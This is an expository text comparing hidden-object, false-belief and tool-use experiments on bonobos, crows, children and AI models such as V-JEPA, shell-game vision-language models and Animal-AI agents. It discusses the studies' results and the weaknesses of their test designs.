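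It is much less clear how far the results apply to other bonobos. Four others began the training, but the researchers dropped them. Two never started pointing at people, even those in plain view, and the other two made little progress in pointing at the person in the photograph. Kanzi needed 12 sessions to pass this stage and mastered it with only one pair of caregivers.

Carvajal and Krupenye think that Kanzi's upbringing gave him a way to answer their question but did not create his ability to keep track of people. That is plausible, since wild vervet monkeys seem to keep track of at least one member of their group. But the study can't show it, because every subject without his training dropped out before the test. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye report that Kanzi could identify the location of pretend objects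 such as imaginary juice, but this also provides no evidence about untrained bonobos.

### Knowing where people are and what they know

Kanzi could point to an occupied barrier by representing only that somebody was there, but he also needed to represent who was where in order to choose the right one. He could do both without any idea of what the hidden caregiver had seen or believed.

In another 2025 study, Krupenye and Luke Townrow tested whether apes are sensitive to what a person has seen. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*, the subjects were Kanzi and two other males, Nyota and Teco. Each bonobo watched someone put a treat under one of three cups, and could have the treat only if Townrow found it. Townrow saw where the treat went in only some of the trials. According to Projeto GAP's *Don't know something?*, he then asked where the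 treat was and waited ten seconds. The ape usually sat still if Townrow had seen the treat being hidden, but quickly pointed to the right cup if he had not.

The bonobos' behaviour therefore depended on what Townrow had seen, although the people were not hidden from them. The experiments with the barriers did not show this. The bonobos may have represented him as not knowing where the treat was, or they may have learned to point whenever something blocked his view. In an article on SciTechDaily, Townrow says it is still an open question whether apes point in order to change their partner's beliefs.

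A false-belief task sets a stricter standard than the bonobo study, in which Townrow sometimes did not know where the treat was but never had reason to think it was somewhere else. In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. If the child used only its knowledge that the marble is in the box and that Sally has returned, it would answer "the box". To answer "the basket", it has to consider what Sally last saw, even though it knows the marble is no longer there.

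An experimenter could build a similar test with Kanzi's barriers. After watching someone put a key behind the left barrier, a caregiver would hide. Someone else would then move the key behind the right barrier while the ape watched, out of the caregiver's sight. An ape might know who was hiding, where they were and where the key was, and still expect the caregiver to come out and go straight to the right barrier, even though the caregiver last saw the key behind the left one.

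## Hidden-object and hidden-person tests applied to machines

An experimenter can test a video model by measuring how wrong its predictions are, since the model cannot search for a hidden toy and has no gaze to time. Vision-language models can instead watch a shell game and name the cup with the ball, and some agents steer a simulated body towards hidden food.

### Prediction error as surprise

Meta trained V-JEPA, a video model, to predict what belongs in large blocks removed from videos. One network, the encoder, turns video into a representation, a long list of numbers that describes what is there. A second network, the predictor, supplies the numbers for the missing parts. Because V-JEPA predicts this representation instead of pixels, it does not have to reproduce every leaf on a tree.

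Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a video model for violation of expectation. The model encodes the first frames of a clip and predicts the representation of the next ones. The encoder then processes the actual next frames, and the researchers add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations. They call the total "surprise", though it measures only prediction error.

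In a made-up example, a ball rolls behind a screen in two clips. Suppose each representation has just three numbers, and the model predicts (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for the moment when the ball should come out. In the possible clip the ball appears, and the encoder gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). In the impossible clip it never appears, and the encoder gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.5).

Possible clip: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2

Impossible clip: 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.0

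The error is larger for the impossible clip, so the model gets this pair right. Guessing would be right half the time.

The real differences are much smaller. IntPhys, a 2019 set of computer-generated clips, includes pairs that test object permanence. On these, V-JEPA's average surprise was 0.560 for possible clips and about 0.57 for impossible ones. The average difference within a pair was 0.0078, or about 1.4%, which is less than surprise usually varies between scenes. The test works because both clips in a pair show the same scene, so whatever makes that scene hard to predict affects both. Without a matching clip, the researchers got better results from a clip's highest surprise than from its average, because averaging dilutes one odd moment with many ordinary ones.

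IntPhys also deals with the problem that Bogartz and his co-authors found in the drawbridge experiment. Its scenes come in sets of four clips that combine two situations with two outcomes. Each outcome is possible in one situation and impossible in the other. If a model predicts one outcome less accurately in both situations, it will get one pair right and the other wrong, and score 50%.

### From PLATO to V-JEPA

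In 2022 Luis Piloto and three colleagues published PLATO, a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology. It learned to give larger errors for impossible events. However, it did not have to learn that the world contains objects, because its input included segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. Some psychologists think infants have a similar advantage because they are born with "core knowledge" about objects.

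V-JEPA had no such help, and nobody trained it on the test clips. It still chose the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. Garrido and his co-authors also tested a smaller version on each physical principle separately. These are the average results for object permanence, from five trained models and 20 untrained networks:

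| Clips | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks serve as a control. They have learned nothing about objects, so any score above 50% must come from superficial cues in the clips. They scored 58.4% on GRASP's tests of whether objects need support.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. On IntPhys's private test clips, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. Both V-JEPA and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

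Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. They found that a model trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. Training repeated this video about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of footage. The result is good evidence that general learning can produce this behaviour, but weak evidence that infants learn it that way.

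### Why the success did not carry over

Four months later, a group that included some of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 clips with realistic scenery, shadows and lighting. In some, the camera turns away from an object and back again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and chance is 50%.

| | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera | Whole main set | Original IntPhys |
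|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 99 | 96 | – |
| V-JEPA | 63 | 68 | 54 | 98 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 59 | 56 | 56 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 63 | 50 | 54 | 59 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 52 | 41 | 49 | 85 |

Even these scores overstate the models' ability. The researchers ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result in each column. When the prediction models had to judge one clip at a time, as the people did, they scored even closer to chance.

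Realistic scenery is probably not the main cause of the drop, because V-JEPA scored only 52% on the easy clips, which have simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, and 57% on the hard ones. Camera movement does not explain the drop either, because V-JEPA did slightly better when the camera moved.

Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory is the cause. Objects in the new clips often stay hidden for longer, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. If an object disappeared before that stretch began, the model has no record of it.

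A high score on the older clips may reflect good prediction from what is visible more than a representation of what is hidden. In the first study, V-JEPA did well when it was given only two frames and had to predict the next 14. If the ball is in view in those two frames, the model can predict what follows without any memory of a hidden object. Garrido and colleagues suggested that the model might do poorly if the ball was shown early and then covered, but they did not test this.

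### Remembering a picture or representing an object

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for that representation directly in V-JEPA 2. They drew a ball moving across a textured background and, from a certain moment, removed the strip containing its path from the model's input. The predictor had to fill in the strip. They compared its prediction with the encoder's representations of two versions of the scene, one in which the ball kept going and one in which it had vanished.

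ViT-H, the middle-sized of the three versions tested, gave an answer closer to "ball present" in 92% of 60 scenes during the first quarter of a second, and in none during the next quarter of a second. The 92% partly reflects a bias toward answering "present", since the model also gave that answer in 30% of scenes that never had a ball.

ViT-H did better when the ball stopped before it disappeared, with answers closer to "present" in 41% of scenes on average. But a program that copied the last visible picture into the gap would have scored 97% or 98%. Remembering a picture is enough when the object stays still, so a test can show that a model represents the object itself only if the object moves while out of sight.

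NVIDIA's Cosmos model predicts the next piece of a video. When a box closed over a ball and stayed still, Cosmos gave evidence of expecting the ball after 1.07 seconds in 97% of scenes, and after 2.13 seconds in 87%. When the box moved and took the ball with it, the figures fell to 53% and 23%.

Xie and Alanwar first used a control in which the moving box had never held a ball, and by that comparison Cosmos seemed to retain information about the box's contents. They then added a second control, in which a ball rolled out of the picture just as an empty box closed. Cosmos predicted a ball in that box at least as strongly as in the box that had held one, so it had apparently retained only the information that there was a ball somewhere.

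V-JEPA 2's encoder kept track of a ball in a moving box. For the whole three and a half seconds after the box closed, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's numbers whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. The same classifier, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes at first and then in none. The model therefore had the information but hardly used it. Some of the information did reach the predictor's output, because a classifier trained on that output could still tell the scenes apart. The model is a little like the infants whose representation of a toy may be strong enough to affect where they look but too weak to guide a search.

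The failure also depends on how much of the picture is hidden. When most of the remaining picture was hidden as well, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, ViT-H kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions did not.

Further training changed how the models predicted hidden objects, though not always as intended. One predictor, trained on ordinary film with objects hidden partway through, kept the ball in its predictions for longer but left it where it was last visible. Another, trained for 3,000 steps on animated boxes, improved from finding the ball in a moving box in 5% of scenes to finding it in all of them. It learned this so thoroughly that it still predicted a ball after the end of the clip had shown an empty space.

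The training with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but control training without hidden boxes raised it to 94.3%. Training on scenes where nothing moved raised it to 93.8%, and training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. A model can evidently improve on IntPhys without learning that a box keeps its contents, so the gain from the box training is not good evidence that the benchmark measures object permanence. This conclusion applies to the researchers' own versions of the model, because they could not reproduce the published scores under the original scoring rule.

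The researchers also trained a predictor on clips of real hands that either closed over a coin or had never held one. It predicted a coin whenever the hand had held one earlier, including every time somebody had taken the coin away before the hand closed. This shortcut would have looked like object permanence if the test had not included removals. When the researchers added removals to the training and trained the encoder too, the model told all three cases apart on eight new clips.

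### Shell games

Solving the shell game requires more than the opening picture. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) first checked an older benchmark, the Perception Test, which includes videos of people swapping cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on those clips, but in many of them one cup was transparent or looked different from the others. On the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, compared with 33% for guessing.

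The researchers then made their own animated games, each with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. Every model they tested in early 2026 scored close to chance. Most were almost perfect when nobody swapped the cups, but got much worse after a single swap. Even with only two cups, the models did no better than guessing.

Liu and Lee read the models' explanations. Some models described a general shuffle and then guessed. Gemini 3 Pro listed each swap and reasoned about the list correctly, but many of the swaps had not happened. It failed to see the movement correctly, so the test is weak evidence of whether it could keep track of a ball if it saw the swaps properly.

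Newer models do far better, provided they can write out their reasoning first. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same videos, on longer ones, and on games that show each swap as a separate picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Video, 5 swaps of cups | Pictures, 10 swaps | Video, 16 swaps of cups | Pictures, 50 swaps |
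|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Sol, immediate answer | 30 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

GPT-6 Sol did better on 50 swaps shown as pictures than on 16 shown in a video, so keeping track over a long game was not its main problem. It may have had more trouble seeing the swaps, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

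Claude's fall from 96% after five swaps to 34% after 16 is harder to explain. If it had the same small chance of losing the ball at every swap, and guessed once it had lost it, the 96% would mean that it kept track in 94% of five-swap games. It should then keep track in 0.94^(16/5), or 82%, of 16-swap games, and score about 88% with lucky guesses. Something other than occasional slips must go wrong in longer games, perhaps in how the model samples the video or how long it keeps reasoning.

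Writing out each step helps so much because each swap acts on the result of the one before. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left and middle puts it in the middle, and then swapping middle and right puts it on the right. A model that writes "the ball is now in the middle" can use that sentence when it processes the next swap, but a model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

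Liu and Lee proved that, if a widely accepted but unproven conjecture in computer science is true, such a model cannot track five or more identical objects in one pass when videos can be arbitrarily long. The proof does not cover two or three cups, so it cannot by itself explain why models failed there. Ye and colleagues found more direct evidence in the Qwen model they had trained on the game. The ball's position appeared about one attention layer later for every two swaps (attention layers combine information from different parts of the input), so the model had no layers left after about ten swaps.

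The researchers therefore altered the model so that each attention layer could use its own earlier results. After training on games of up to 30 swaps, this version, RecurrentVLM, solved 99% of games with 50 swaps, answering in a single word. To find out where it kept the ball's position, the researchers copied its memory of one game into another game halfway through. In 98% of cases, its later answers matched the game the memory came from. An experimenter cannot do anything like this with a child or a dog. The result shows that the model kept a record of the hidden ball and used it to answer.

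On general questions about video, RecurrentVLM did slightly worse than the same model without the change, and its score for putting events in order fell by 7.7 percentage points. Its designers think it keeps the latest state and overwrites earlier details. It had also trained on thousands of shell games, so its results are evidence that a machine can represent a hidden object, but not that machines learn to do so from ordinary video.

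### Do generated worlds keep what is out of view?

A video generator has to produce the next part of a scene, including objects that come back into view. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such models the first half of short animated scenes. Twenty people compared pairs of the resulting videos without knowing which model had made each one.

Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first, each winning about 78% of its comparisons. A smaller model that the researchers trained on 1.5 million similar scenes came third. These results only rank the models against each other, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still lose track of many objects. The raters judged realism and fit to the written description as well as permanence. Half the models were built to repaint an existing clip, which makes it hard for them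 to show what happens next.

Individual mistakes are more informative. In one scene, three balls roll into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash showed four coming out. In another, a ball lies under the front cup on a turntable that turns 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but then lifted the cup that was now at the front, instead of the one covering the ball. It tracked the ball's original position rather than the ball itself, much as Cosmos did with the moving box, although this is a single example.

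*MemoBench* (2026) tests whether models bring back objects that leave the view and should return, and no model scored above 0.6 on this. Some generators got high marks for consistency because they hardly moved the camera, so they seldom had to remember an object that was out of view. Generators that accepted instructions for moving the camera did turn away from objects, but they still did not preserve them reliably.

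### Searching for food in Animal-AI

All of these models only watch, but an agent in the Animal-AI arena has to go to the food, as a dog or an ape would. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced the arena, describes an agent that sees a three-dimensional scene from its own position and senses its own speed. The paper warns that an artificial agent may fail a test because it cannot steer round an obstacle, a skill that animal researchers take for granted.

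In 2019, more than 60 entrants competed to build agents for a set of animal tests they had not seen. The organisers later released the tests as the Animal-AI Testbed. One of its ten levels covers object permanence and working memory, and another includes tools. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents the arena as a virtual laboratory where researchers can rebuild classic experiments on hidden objects.

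A hidden-object test can easily fail to test object permanence. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a related arena for an agent with limbs, has a test in which food moves behind a wall from one side. A barrier divides the space behind the wall, with the food on one side and a hole on the other. If the food stays on the side where it disappeared, an agent could succeed by heading for the place where it last saw the food, without representing the food as still existing.

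A designer could separate these explanations with a ramp. In this invented example, the food always enters behind the left end of a wall.

| Trial | Agent that heads for where food was last in view | Agent that follows the slope | Agent that works out where the food is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, food stays at the left | Finds it | Guesses | Finds it |
| Ramp carries the food to the right | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
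| Same ramp, but the food bounces back into view at the left | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Same ramp behind a transparent wall | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |

The first agent would fail the second trial, and the second agent would fail the third. An agent that fails the fourth trial probably cannot steer properly or has not learned to go for food, so its other failures are not evidence about how it handles hidden objects. Even a clear failure on the second trial alone would be ambiguous, because an agent could represent the food but not know what ramps do.

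In 2022 Voudouris and colleagues built O-PIAAGETS, a battery of hidden-object tests in Animal-AI. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes using it on 30 artificial agents created with known abilities. Some had object permanence but were weak in one other way, like a dog that is distracted by a moving container. Others, the "fraudsters", lacked object permanence but behaved in a sophisticated way that resembled it. Researchers could then check whether the pattern of scores identified each kind of agent. Animal psychologists cannot check their own methods this way, because nobody can breed a dog that is known to lack object permanence.

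*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) let language models control the agent in tests from the Testbed, without special training. Children did better than the models of the time. These tests rule out some of the shortcuts available in a written quiz, but they add other ways to fail. A model may reason correctly about hidden food and still fail because it can't turn pictures into a sequence of movements.

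### Hidden people and what they believe

Kanzi had to remember which caregiver was behind which barrier. Some machine tests are similar but use objects. Ye and colleagues hid up to three balls under three or five cups and asked about one of the balls at the end. After 50 swaps, RecurrentVLM was right in 87% to 100% of games, depending on the numbers of balls and cups. To be right consistently, it had to track which ball was under which cup, not just which cups were occupied.

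Engineers have also trained trackers, programs that follow things through a video, to keep track of an object while another object completely hides it. A tracker that labels a pedestrian "person 2" and finds the same person again behind a parked van has solved part of Kanzi's problem. It does this by matching positions or appearance, and its label doesn't record what the pedestrian could see from behind the van.

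A fair machine version of the Kanzi experiment would be easy to film. Two people hide behind three barriers, the barriers move, and the model is shown a photograph of one person and has to choose the barrier that person is behind. As with Kanzi, the experimenter should count choices of an empty barrier separately from choices of the wrong person. The third experiment, with voices and no view of the people hiding, would be especially useful because a model could not pass it by tracking someone's clothing through the video.

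Most machine tests of what a hidden person believes use written stories instead of film. *Situation Perception* (2026) cites two studies from 2024, one by Kosinski and one by Strachan and colleagues. Kosinski wrote new stories in the style of the Sally–Anne test, so that models could not have memorised them. Each story came with controls in which the character saw the object being moved or the two hiding places were swapped. A model got credit for a story only if it answered the story and all its controls correctly. GPT-4 did so for most stories, and earlier models for few or none. Strachan and colleagues compared models with a large group of people and found that GPT-4 did about as well as the people on false beliefs.

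Small changes to a story can undo such success. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a familiar story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the usual version, someone who reads the label and cannot see inside should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the bag held chocolate. It had apparently followed the story's usual pattern without accounting for what the person could see.

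Ullman tested a model older than GPT-4, and all of these models are now several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do. His method is still good, for the same reason that the ramp works in Animal-AI. A model that has learned "label means belief" and one that considers what the person has seen give the same answer in the ordinary story, but different answers when the bag is transparent. Unlike Kanzi's task, though, the stories state where everyone is and what they saw. A test using film could require a model to work this out for itself and then predict where a hidden person would look for a key.

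## Tool-use tests with children, animals and machines

In most tool-use tests, the subject can see the reward and must work out how to get it. Psychologists call it tool use when a subject controls one object to move or change another, for example by pushing food out of a tube with a stick. A subject may be able to use a tool it is given, choose a suitable one from several, make one, or understand why it works. Subjects often have some of these abilities without the others.

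In AI research, "tool use" more often means that a language model sends a request to another program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and uses the reply. This requires no knowledge of weight, shape or solidity. *Beyond APIs* (2026) tests whether models understand physical tools. Its title refers to this difference, since an API is the interface through which one program calls another.

### The trap tube

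The rooks' tube in 2006 was a variation on the trap tube, which researchers first designed for capuchin monkeys. The original tube has a hole in the middle with a small trap below, and the food lies to one side of the hole. The animal can push the food out by inserting a stick at the end farther from the food, but inserting it at the nearer end pushes the food into the trap.

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli took four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube with a stick and tested them on a tube with a trap in the centre. After 140 trials each, three still did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials, but further tests showed that it was following a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. When the researchers moved the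 trap off centre, so that this rule sometimes failed, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two of five learned to avoid the trap. With the trap off centre, one of these made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees were not following a distance rule and probably understood how their action affected the food. But the single mistake came on the first attempt, and the other chimpanzee's mistakes also started early, so both may have begun with the distance rule and quickly replaced it. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* adds that moving the trap cannot exclude another simple rule, pushing the food away from the trap.

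To test for such rules, researchers turned the tube over so that the trap was above the food and could not catch it. Povinelli and James Reaux did this in 2000 with Megan, the only one of their four chimpanzees that had learned the task. She still inserted the stick at the far end in 39 of 40 trials. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would have no reason to prefer either end, and concluded that Megan did not understand it.

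### What people do with a harmless trap

In 2005 psychologists at the University of Redlands in California gave similar tubes to ten students, with chocolates as the reward.

| Tube | What the students did |
|---|---|
| Working trap, with a way to avoid it | Chose the correct end in all 50 trials |
| Inverted trap, chocolate nearer one end | Inserted the stick at the far end in 36 of 40 trials |
| Inverted trap, chocolate in the middle | Chose each end in 10 of 20 trials |
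| No trap, chocolate nearer one end | Inserted the stick at the far end in 16 of 20 trials |

The students behaved much as Megan had, although they clearly understood traps. They seem to have preferred to move the chocolate the shorter distance, which means pushing from the far end whether or not there is a trap. They were not avoiding the inverted trap itself, because they showed no preference when the chocolate was in the middle.

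People did avoid a harmless hole in another experiment. The psychologists showed 19 students two drawings, each of a table with two rakes, either of which would bring in the reward. One side of the table had a hole where it could not catch anything. For each drawing, 15 or 16 students chose the side with no hole, and most explained that this made losing the reward less likely. Avoiding the hole is a sensible precaution for someone who understands that things fall into holes.

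These results undermine the argument about Megan, which depends on the assumption that a subject with causal understanding will be indifferent to a harmless trap. They don't show that she understood the trap, since she could still have been following a rule. Passing the control is also weak evidence of causal understanding. The same psychologists had a cat that chose evenly between the two sides once the hole was harmless. By the logic of the control, the cat would have understood traps better than the chimpanzees did. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, point out that an animal relying on a specific visual cue would also choose at random once the trap looked different.

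### Traps that require opposite responses

In a better control, an animal does worse if it follows the old rule. The rooks first learned to avoid a working trap in a tube that also had a harmless one. The working trap had a black disc at the bottom. One kind of harmless trap had the disc at the top, so food slid across it. The other had no disc, so food fell through and the bird could pick it up. Seven of eight birds learned this in 30 to 140 trials. The experimenters then built two tubes that each contained both kinds of harmless trap.

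| What the experimenters changed | How the food can come out | Correct response to the trap with a disc on top |
|---|---|---|
| They plugged both ends of the tube | Through the open hole | Pull the food away from it |
| They lowered the tube onto a shelf | Across the disc and out of the end | Pull the food towards it |

A bird with a fixed response to the disc would pass one test and fail the other. Only one of the seven birds passed both, and the rest were at chance, but that one success is unlikely to be luck. If a pass is at least 15 correct choices out of 20, a guessing bird would pass a given test about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would pass both is about 0.3%.

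In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use* (2009), chimpanzees could move the food with their fingers instead of a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 66 trials on average, and one passed both of the harder tests. These experienced chimpanzees then succeeded quickly with a new trap that looked quite different, while all but one of the inexperienced ones failed to learn it in 150 trials. Handling a stick therefore seems to have hidden some of what chimpanzees can learn about traps. Small details of a test also matter, as a comparison with rakes showed. Twenty chimpanzees performed at chance when they had to choose between two rakes already in place, but when they had one rake to position themselves, 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial.

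The demands of handling a tool may also explain conflicting results with children. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-olds had difficulty with the trap tube and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not they were causally relevant. But Seed and Call tested eight three-and-a-half-year-olds with a trap box like the one used with the chimpanzees, and all eight passed.

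Seed and Call also covered the box and put stickers on the cover where the traps and barriers were. A child could still learn from the stickers which way to move the reward, but none of the three-and-a-half-year-olds and only half of the six-and-a-half-year-olds did so in 40 trials. A similar experiment with apes used one intact string and one broken string. Eight of 12 apes learned to pull the intact one when they could see the strings, but none learned in 100 trials when a lid hid the middle of both strings, even though strings matching those underneath were stuck on top of it.

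If the apes had only associated the sight of a gap with failure, the gap on the lid should have worked nearly as well as a cue. Seed and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the apes used knowledge of connected objects. Association could still explain the result if animals are predisposed to learn about a gap in the thing they are pulling and to ignore one on a lid. This is possible, but the predisposition would have to include much of the relevant physics.

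### Making a hook

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent straight pieces of garden wire into hooks and used them to lift a small bucket of food out of a plastic well. Biologists knew that wild crows of her species cut hooked tools from forked twigs, but not that they also bent tools, so Betty seemed to have invented a solution to a new problem. She became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

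Fourteen years later, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, offered a simpler explanation for Betty's wire-bending. They watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of the crows also bent the shaft. One wedged its stick into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had with her wire. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous movement bends soft wire sharply. Betty was caught in the wild when young, so she may have been following a routine she already had.

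Rutz and his co-authors don't claim that this rules out causal understanding. In later tests, Betty changed her technique for a new material, aluminium strips, and she partly straightened strips that were too curved. But the original experiment lacked a control task in which she did not need to bend the wire. If she had bent it anyway, that would have suggested she was following a routine. The researchers think rooks provide a more convincing case, because captive rooks have made hooks from wire even though nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to find food.

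New Caledonian crows learn some of their tool-making. Some cut tapered tools from leaves, and *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that young birds closely watch their parents and take a year or more to reach adult skill. Captive adults that already used sticks did not make leaf tools when researchers gave them the leaves. A crow's tool may therefore reflect an inherited tendency, practice and copying as well as any invention of its own.

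Children have surprising trouble with Betty's task. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) asked children to get a bucket out of a tube. Children aged four to seven chose a hook when one was available, but those aged three to five consistently failed to make one. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* describes a later version in which each child first practised bending pipe cleaners around a pen, then had a minute to get a sticker out of the bucket with a straight pipe cleaner. If the child failed, the experimenter showed them how to make a hook.

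Fewer than 10% of British four- and five-year-olds solve the hook-making problem on their own, but after a demonstration almost all children, including three-year-olds, can make a hook and use it. According to a summary on the Cognition and Culture website, just over half succeed unaided at eight, and 80% at ten. The summary also reports similar results for African Bushman children, who grow up with fewer ready-made tools, so a lack of practice at making things is probably not the main reason young children fail.

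These children can bend a pipe cleaner and recognise a useful hook, so the hardest part may be thinking of a hook. The University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation* describes experiments in which children used a ready-made hook before they had to make one. This experience, which was closer to what crows had before their tests, made the children significantly more likely to succeed. With that help, children of four to seven did at least as well as the birds. Failure to invent a hook is therefore poor evidence that a child does not understand hooks. Nor does copying one show much understanding, because a child can repeat an adult's movements without knowing why the bend matters.

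### The Virtual Tools game

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduces a game that both people and programs can play. The player has to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three unfamiliar tools in a two-dimensional scene. Gravity and collisions then determine what happens, and the player can't intervene. After a failure, the player can reset the scene and try again.

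The researchers tested 94 people on 14 levels each, from a set of 20. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. The researchers then wrote a program to explain how people solve such problems so quickly, which works as follows:

1. It picks a movable object and proposes placing a tool just above or below it.
2. It runs four simulations of what would happen, with slightly different collisions in each.
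3. If the predicted result is good enough, it makes that move. If it has considered several moves without finding a good one, it makes the best so far.
4. It uses both the simulated and the real results to concentrate later proposals on more promising places.

The program scores a proposed move by how much difference the tool makes:

score = 1 − (average closest distance to the goal with the tool ÷ closest distance without it)

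Suppose the red ball comes no closer than 40 units to the goal without a tool. If its closest distances in the four simulations with the tool are 0, 10, 20 and 30 units, the average is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/40, or about 0.63. A tool that leaves the ball's path unchanged scores 0, even if the ball was already passing close to the goal.

The program needed an average of 4.2 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and mostly the same levels were hard for both. Without adjustment, it also matched people well on ten new levels. It matched people's performance on the original levels less well when the researchers removed the simulations, the sensible first proposals or the learning from results. A reinforcement-learning program trained on 4,500 random levels did barely better than chance, so at least for that program, extensive training on similar problems was no substitute for simulation.

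This is good evidence that a few rough simulations are enough to produce human-like tool use in the game. But the researchers gave the program a physics engine, so the results do not show how a machine, or a child, could learn the physics. The program also missed things that people notice. In one extra level, many people quickly spotted that a tool fitted a hole suspiciously well, but the program solved the level only 10% of the time.

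### Language models and unusual tools

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared how children and language models choose objects for unfamiliar uses. For example, someone without a compass needs to draw a circle and has a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass, but the teapot's round base would help draw the circle. Children usually chose objects like the teapot, and the models did so less often. Those models are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because it separates an object's usual associations from the shape that makes it suitable.

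Recent benchmarks use pictures and cover more of the abilities involved in tool use. *PhysToolBench* (2025) asks questions about images at three levels: what a tool is for, how it works, and how to make a substitute from nearby objects when no ordinary tool is available. The researchers tested 32 models, including some that robot-control programs are built on, and reported a significant deficiency in their understanding of tools. The models only answered questions, so the results do not show that they failed at using tools.

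*Beyond APIs* tests whether a model can recognise tools separately from whether it can choose the right ones. In one task, the model lists all the tools in a cluttered picture. In the other, it is given a goal, such as bonding the pieces of a cracked pot, and has to pick the right tools from among distractors and plan the steps. If a model passes the first task but fails the second, poor perception doesn't explain the failure. However, a Gemini model wrote the problems and another Google model drew the pictures, with people checking the results. Problems written by a language model may well favour the conventional uses of tools that such models have learned from text.

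For *ToolDex* (2026), researchers recorded people using tools in creative ways. Models had to name every object that could do the job and mark the chosen tool with a box. The score for a box was the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. Gemini and Qwen models often named a plausible tool but put the box in the wrong place.

*ToolDex* attributes the gap to models reasoning better about meaning than about exact position. That is plausible, but the two measures are not equally strict. An answer counts as correct if any of the named tools matches the one the person used, so a model can improve its chances by naming more tools. The box score is strict for long, thin objects. If a box around a screwdriver is the right size but lies one screwdriver's width to the side, it scores zero.

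Locating the tool poorly would still matter for a robot, which has to grasp the tool as well as name it. *ToolDex* also compares methods of turning human demonstrations into robot actions, including direct copying of the movements and reinforcement learning. A robot that succeeds by copying has shown that it can reproduce a skill, but like the child who copies a hook, it may not know why the tool works.

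### Ruling out other explanations

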